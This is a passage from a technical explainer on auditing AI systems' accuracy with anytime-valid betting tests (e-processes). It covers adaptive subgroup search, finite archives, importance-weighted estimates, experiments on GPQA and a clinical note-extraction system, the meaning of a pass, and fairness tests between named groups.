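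Li detects such shifts with a betting test like the test martingales above. In 60 runs where the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the test detected the change every time and never attributed it to the product. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the runs where nothing had changed.

An auditor can use anchors with an archive too, by having each new scanner version label the same few hundred transcripts. The auditor should also scan transcripts from both periods together, in random order, so that if the provider replaces the scanner's model halfway through, the change affects both periods about equally.

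## Choosing old transcripts to grade by hand, and what a pass shows

A scanner can label a whole archive cheaply, but some grades need an expert. If a doctor has to compare each answer with a patient's notes, the auditor may be able to afford only 50 grades. An auditor who finds two wrong answers about housing will naturally check more answers about housing. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that practitioners often work this way, with as few as 10 to 50 cases. The auditor has not decided in advance when to stop, and because the graded cases are not a random sample, their average is a poor estimate of the system's average.

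### Two null hypotheses

Let V(S) be the system's average score on a subgroup S of its inputs, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The auditor chooses a score threshold q and a minimum share of inputs ε. A *failure mode* is a subgroup S that contains at least a share ε of the inputs and has V(S) < q.

The *model's null hypothesis* is that the system has no failure mode:

V(S) ≥ q for every subgroup S with a share of at least ε.

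The *auditor's null hypothesis* is about the search. Before each grade, the auditor picks a subgroup, using any strategy that relies only on earlier grades. Call these picks S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on. The hypothesis is that the strategy settles on failure modes by pick m at the latest:

there is a τ ≤ m such that V(Sₜ) < q for every t ≥ τ.

The number m is the search budget. Rejecting the model's null hypothesis shows that a failure mode exists, but not necessarily which subgroup fails or how badly. An auditor who instead rejects the auditor's null hypothesis declares that the system has passed this particular audit.

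### Betting on the next grade

Zhou and colleagues test the model's null hypothesis with an *e-process*, a running total that is an e-value whenever the auditor stops. The simplest version is a likelihood ratio. The bettor fixes a number δ in advance, and each grade multiplies her capital by

(q − δ)/q if the answer is correct, or (1 − q + δ)/(1 − q) if it is wrong.

With q = 0.83 and δ = 0.23, she bets that 60 percent of answers are correct. The factors are 0.60/0.83 ≈ 0.72 and 0.40/0.17 ≈ 2.35. In this invented run, an auditor checks a system that extracts information from clinical notes:

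| Grade | Subgroup picked | Answer | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Housing | Correct | 0.72 |
| 2 | Mental health | Wrong | 1.70 |
| 3 | Mental health | Correct | 1.23 |
| 4 | Patient contacts | Wrong | 2.89 |
| 5 | Patient contacts | Wrong | 6.81 |
| 6 | Patient contacts | Correct | 4.92 |
| 7 | Patient contacts | Wrong | 11.6 |
| 8 | Patient contacts | Wrong | 27.2 |

The capital passes 20 after eight grades, so the auditor can reject the model's null hypothesis at the 5 percent level. Getting there in eight took some luck, since the bettor typically needs about 20 grades when the true rate is 60 percent.

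The result does not need to be adjusted for the auditor's two switches of subgroup, even though the auditor made them in response to the grades. Under the null hypothesis, every large enough subgroup scores at least 83 percent, so the bet is at best fair for any subgroup the auditor picks. The expected factor is 1 at exactly 83 percent and 0.89 at 90 percent. The auditor also cannot choose a transcript by its grade, because nobody has graded it yet. This has the same effect as hiding outcomes from test designers, but without an existing outcome that could leak.

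An auditor can still spoil this protection by reading the answers before choosing a transcript. Someone who skims ten transcripts and picks the one with an obvious mistake already more or less knows the grade. The safe procedure is to define the subgroup by the system's inputs and pick the transcript with a random number generator.

### Adjusting the bet to the search

A system with a true rate of 79 percent fails the threshold of 83, but a fixed bet on 60 percent is too aggressive and loses money in the long run. The adaptive version therefore replaces q − δ with an estimate from the earlier grades that is always below q. Zhou and colleagues compute this estimate as a weighted average of several candidate rates, with more weight on those that fit the earlier grades better. With candidates of 40, 60 and 80 percent and a standard choice of weights, the run above ends at about 30 dollars instead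 of 27.

Most searches also start by looking in the wrong places, and the bettor loses money during that time. The changepoint version splits the dollar among many possible starting times and doesn't bet each share until its starting time. Suppose ten earlier grades preceded the eight in the table, all of them correct except the fifth. The plain bet on 60 percent would end at 3.5 dollars. A dollar split equally among the first 20 starting times would end at about 11 dollars, because many of the shares missed the early losses. Both versions are valid because the bettor sets the shares in advance and each bet before seeing its grade.

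### When the archive is finite

The method assumes that each case is a fresh random draw from the chosen subgroup and that its score depends only on the input. In an old archive, the transcripts and the correct grades are already fixed. The only randomness is then the order in which the auditor draws the entries, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas explain in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020).

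The odds therefore change as the auditor removes entries. If a category has N entries and the hypothesis is that a fraction q of them are correct, the chance that the next one is correct is

(N × q − number correct so far) / (N − number graded so far).

*Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) bases its bets for finite populations on this formula. In a category of 81 notes, a threshold of 83 percent corresponds to 67.2 correct answers. If the first 20 grades are all correct, the remaining 61 notes need only 47.2 correct answers, or 77 percent. A bettor who still used the odds for 83 percent would expect to multiply her capital by 1.09 on the next grade, even if the category just met the threshold. Her capital would then no longer be a valid e-process, so the auditor has to recompute the odds after each draw.

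The model's null hypothesis, that every subgroup of 5 percent reaches the threshold, is false for almost any finite archive if taken literally. If 12 percent of the answers are wrong, for example, a subgroup of 5 percent can consist entirely of wrong answers, and the system scores zero on it. The auditor can avoid this problem by writing down the permitted subgroups before grading, or by treating the archive as a sample and making a claim about how the system tends to perform on such inputs.

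Some faults are too small to find by sampling. If a system is right on 79 percent of a category, even the best bet against a claim of 83 percent needs about 560 independent grades to reach 20 dollars. The category has only 81 notes, so the auditor would do better to grade them all and count how many are right.

#### Getting an average from a targeted search

An auditor who records the probability of each pick can also estimate the average for the whole archive. *CELEUS* (2026) presents a method that, like prediction-powered inference, corrects automatic guesses with actual grades, but it lets the auditor favour some transcripts over others. Suppose a scanner's guesses imply that 10 percent of 1,000 answers are wrong. The auditor first draws a transcript to which the scanner gave a 50 percent chance of being wrong, and it is wrong. If the auditor had given this transcript a 0.4 percent chance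 of selection, the estimate from this draw is

0.10 + (1 − 0.5)/(1,000 × 0.004) = 0.225.

If every transcript had had the same 0.1 percent chance of being selected, the estimate would have been 0.60. Dividing by the selection probability keeps the auditor's preference for suspicious transcripts from biasing the result. Single estimates are very noisy but correct on average, and the method uses a betting procedure to turn them into a confidence sequence. In experiments, it needed 54 to 62 percent fewer graded samples than the comparison methods to reach the desired precision. The intervals cover the average of the whole archive, not the average of each subgroup.

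Accountants have the same problem when they check a company's transactions by hand. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses an AI system's scores to weight the random draws and stops relying on scores that turn out to be uninformative.

### Two experiments

Zhou and colleagues first simulated failures on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They gave an imaginary AI system at least an 85 percent chance of answering each biology and physics question correctly. In chemistry the chance was 25 to 40 percent for a large fault, 50 to 75 percent for a medium one, 60 to 77 percent for a small one and 92 to 96 percent for no fault. The threshold was 85 percent, a failure mode had to cover at least 5 percent of the inputs, and each audit could use up to 250 grades.

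The adaptive auditor was a program that retrained a small group of neural networks after every grade to predict where the system would fail. It did not see the subject of a question. Of the four betting methods, combining adaptive bets with changepoints detected failures most often. Adaptive bets without changepoints did less well because they also covered the period when the auditor was still learning. An auditor who knew the weak subgroup from the start could finish in as few as 15 to 25 grades.

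No method reported a failure mode in the sound system, but this check was fairly easy because every question in that system met the threshold. It could not show whether an auditor who picks out individual hard questions would raise false alarms about an otherwise sound subgroup. This matters because, according to the paper's appendix, the auditor chooses the question with the lowest predicted accuracy rather than drawing at random from the weakest 5 percent.

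The second experiment used real grades for a language-model system that extracts patients' social needs from clinical notes. *When the Domain Expert Has No Time* (Kothari, Vossler and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's development at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Experts had already annotated 81 notes in 28 categories such as housing and substance use, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with them 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent by category. With q = 0.83, 11 of the 28 categories fell below the threshold.

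Zhou's team revealed these grades to the auditor one at a time, up to 400 per audit, and repeated the audit 40 times. The auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. The combined betting method again detected the problem most often and with the fewest grades, except for an auditor who knew in advance which categories were weak.

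One category makes up 3.6 percent of the comparisons, below the 5 percent minimum for a failure mode. The null hypothesis is still false, because the two worst categories, priority cases at 58 percent and patient contacts at 68 percent, together make up 7.1 percent of the comparisons and average 63 percent. But an auditor who cares about single categories should set ε lower.

### What a pass means

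To declare a pass, the auditor bets in the opposite direction, on a success rate above q. If q is 0.83 and the auditor bets on a success rate of 93 percent, each correct answer multiplies the capital by 1.12 and each wrong one by 0.41. Reaching 20 dollars takes 27 correct answers in a row, and each wrong answer requires about eight more correct answers to make up for it.

These bets start only at pick m. With a budget of 40, as in the clinical experiment, this bet can't produce a pass before grade 66. Zhou and colleagues prove that starting sooner would help little, because before pick m, any test that falsely passes at most 5 percent of the time also correctly passes at most 5 percent of the time.

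The proof compares two searches with the same first 39 picks. From pick 40 onwards, one search picks only failure modes and the other does not. The first 39 grades come from the same subgroups in both searches, so any test based on those grades passes both equally often. A valid test may pass the first search at most 5 percent of the time, and therefore the second too. Good early grades can't justify a pass, because the auditor may be about to find failure modes.

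A pass is a statement about the search, and a poor search makes it easy to get. There are three possible situations:

| Does the system have a failure mode? | Does the search settle on failure modes by pick m? | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Pass |
| Yes | Yes | Failure mode found |
| Yes | No | Either |

In the last row, both null hypotheses are false, so a pass is mathematically correct even though the system is faulty. In the GPQA experiment, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a failure mode. Suppose a weak subgroup makes up 5 percent of an archive and the system is right on 58 percent of it. An auditor who grades 40 transcripts at random will see, on average, two from that subgroup and fewer than one wrong answer among them.

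The two null hypotheses can never both be true, because a search cannot settle on failure modes that don't exist. The auditor can therefore run both tests at the 5 percent level without correcting for multiple testing.

A pass shows general robustness only under the strong condition that the search is *asymptotically consistent*. This means that if any failure mode exists, the picks eventually settle on subgroups below the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for such a search, passing the audit and having no failure mode become equivalent as m grows without limit. Random sampling can meet the condition if the auditor uses the grades to train a model that eventually learns where the system is weak. The theorem gives no rate, so it does not establish whether a budget of 40 is enough. In a finite archive, the auditor would run out of transcripts before reaching the limit.

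The budget, m, should therefore depend on the audit's purpose. An auditor can set m to the number of cases a typical user might try, so that a pass is relevant to what that user would encounter. An audit for rare or dangerous failures should use a larger m. In either case, an auditor who reports a pass should also report m, the threshold, the minimum subgroup size and how the search was done.

### Groups named in advance

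Auditors often know which groups they care about. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, test whether a system treats two named groups equally, for example whether a lender approves equal shares of creditworthy men and women. The bettor takes one decision from each group and multiplies her capital by

1 + λ × (Y₀ − Y₁),

where Y₀ and Y₁ are the two decisions (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) and she fixes λ, between −1 and 1, before seeing them. With λ = 0.5, her capital grows by half if only the first applicant gets a loan, shrinks by half if only the second does, and otherwise stays the same. If the approval rates are equal, she can expect no profit. The method was designed for monitoring live systems, but it also works on stored data if the auditor reveals the entries one at a time.

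Equal treatment is a different standard from a minimum score. If the threshold is 83 percent, a system that is right 60 percent of the time in every group fails despite treating the groups equally. A system can also pass with unequal results, such as 99 percent in one group and 90 percent in another.

The two methods also handle large numbers of groups differently. Chugg and colleagues compare each group with the next one on the list and raise the threshold in proportion to the number of comparisons. With 28 categories there are 27 comparisons, so one of them has to reach 27/0.05 = 540 dollars to raise an alarm. In Zhou's method the auditor starts with one dollar and carries the balance from one subgroup to the next, so the threshold stays at 20 dollars, but losses on sound subgroups leave less to bet on later ones. The method with the higher threshold gives a more specific result, because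 an alarm identifies the two groups that differ.

With a list of named groups, the auditor can also define a pass that doesn't depend on how good a search is. The auditor bets separately, for each category, against the claim that the system's accuracy is below 83 percent, and declares a pass only if every bet reaches 20. If the system were right 95 percent of the time in all 28 categories, this would take about 45 independent grades per category, or about 1,250 in total.
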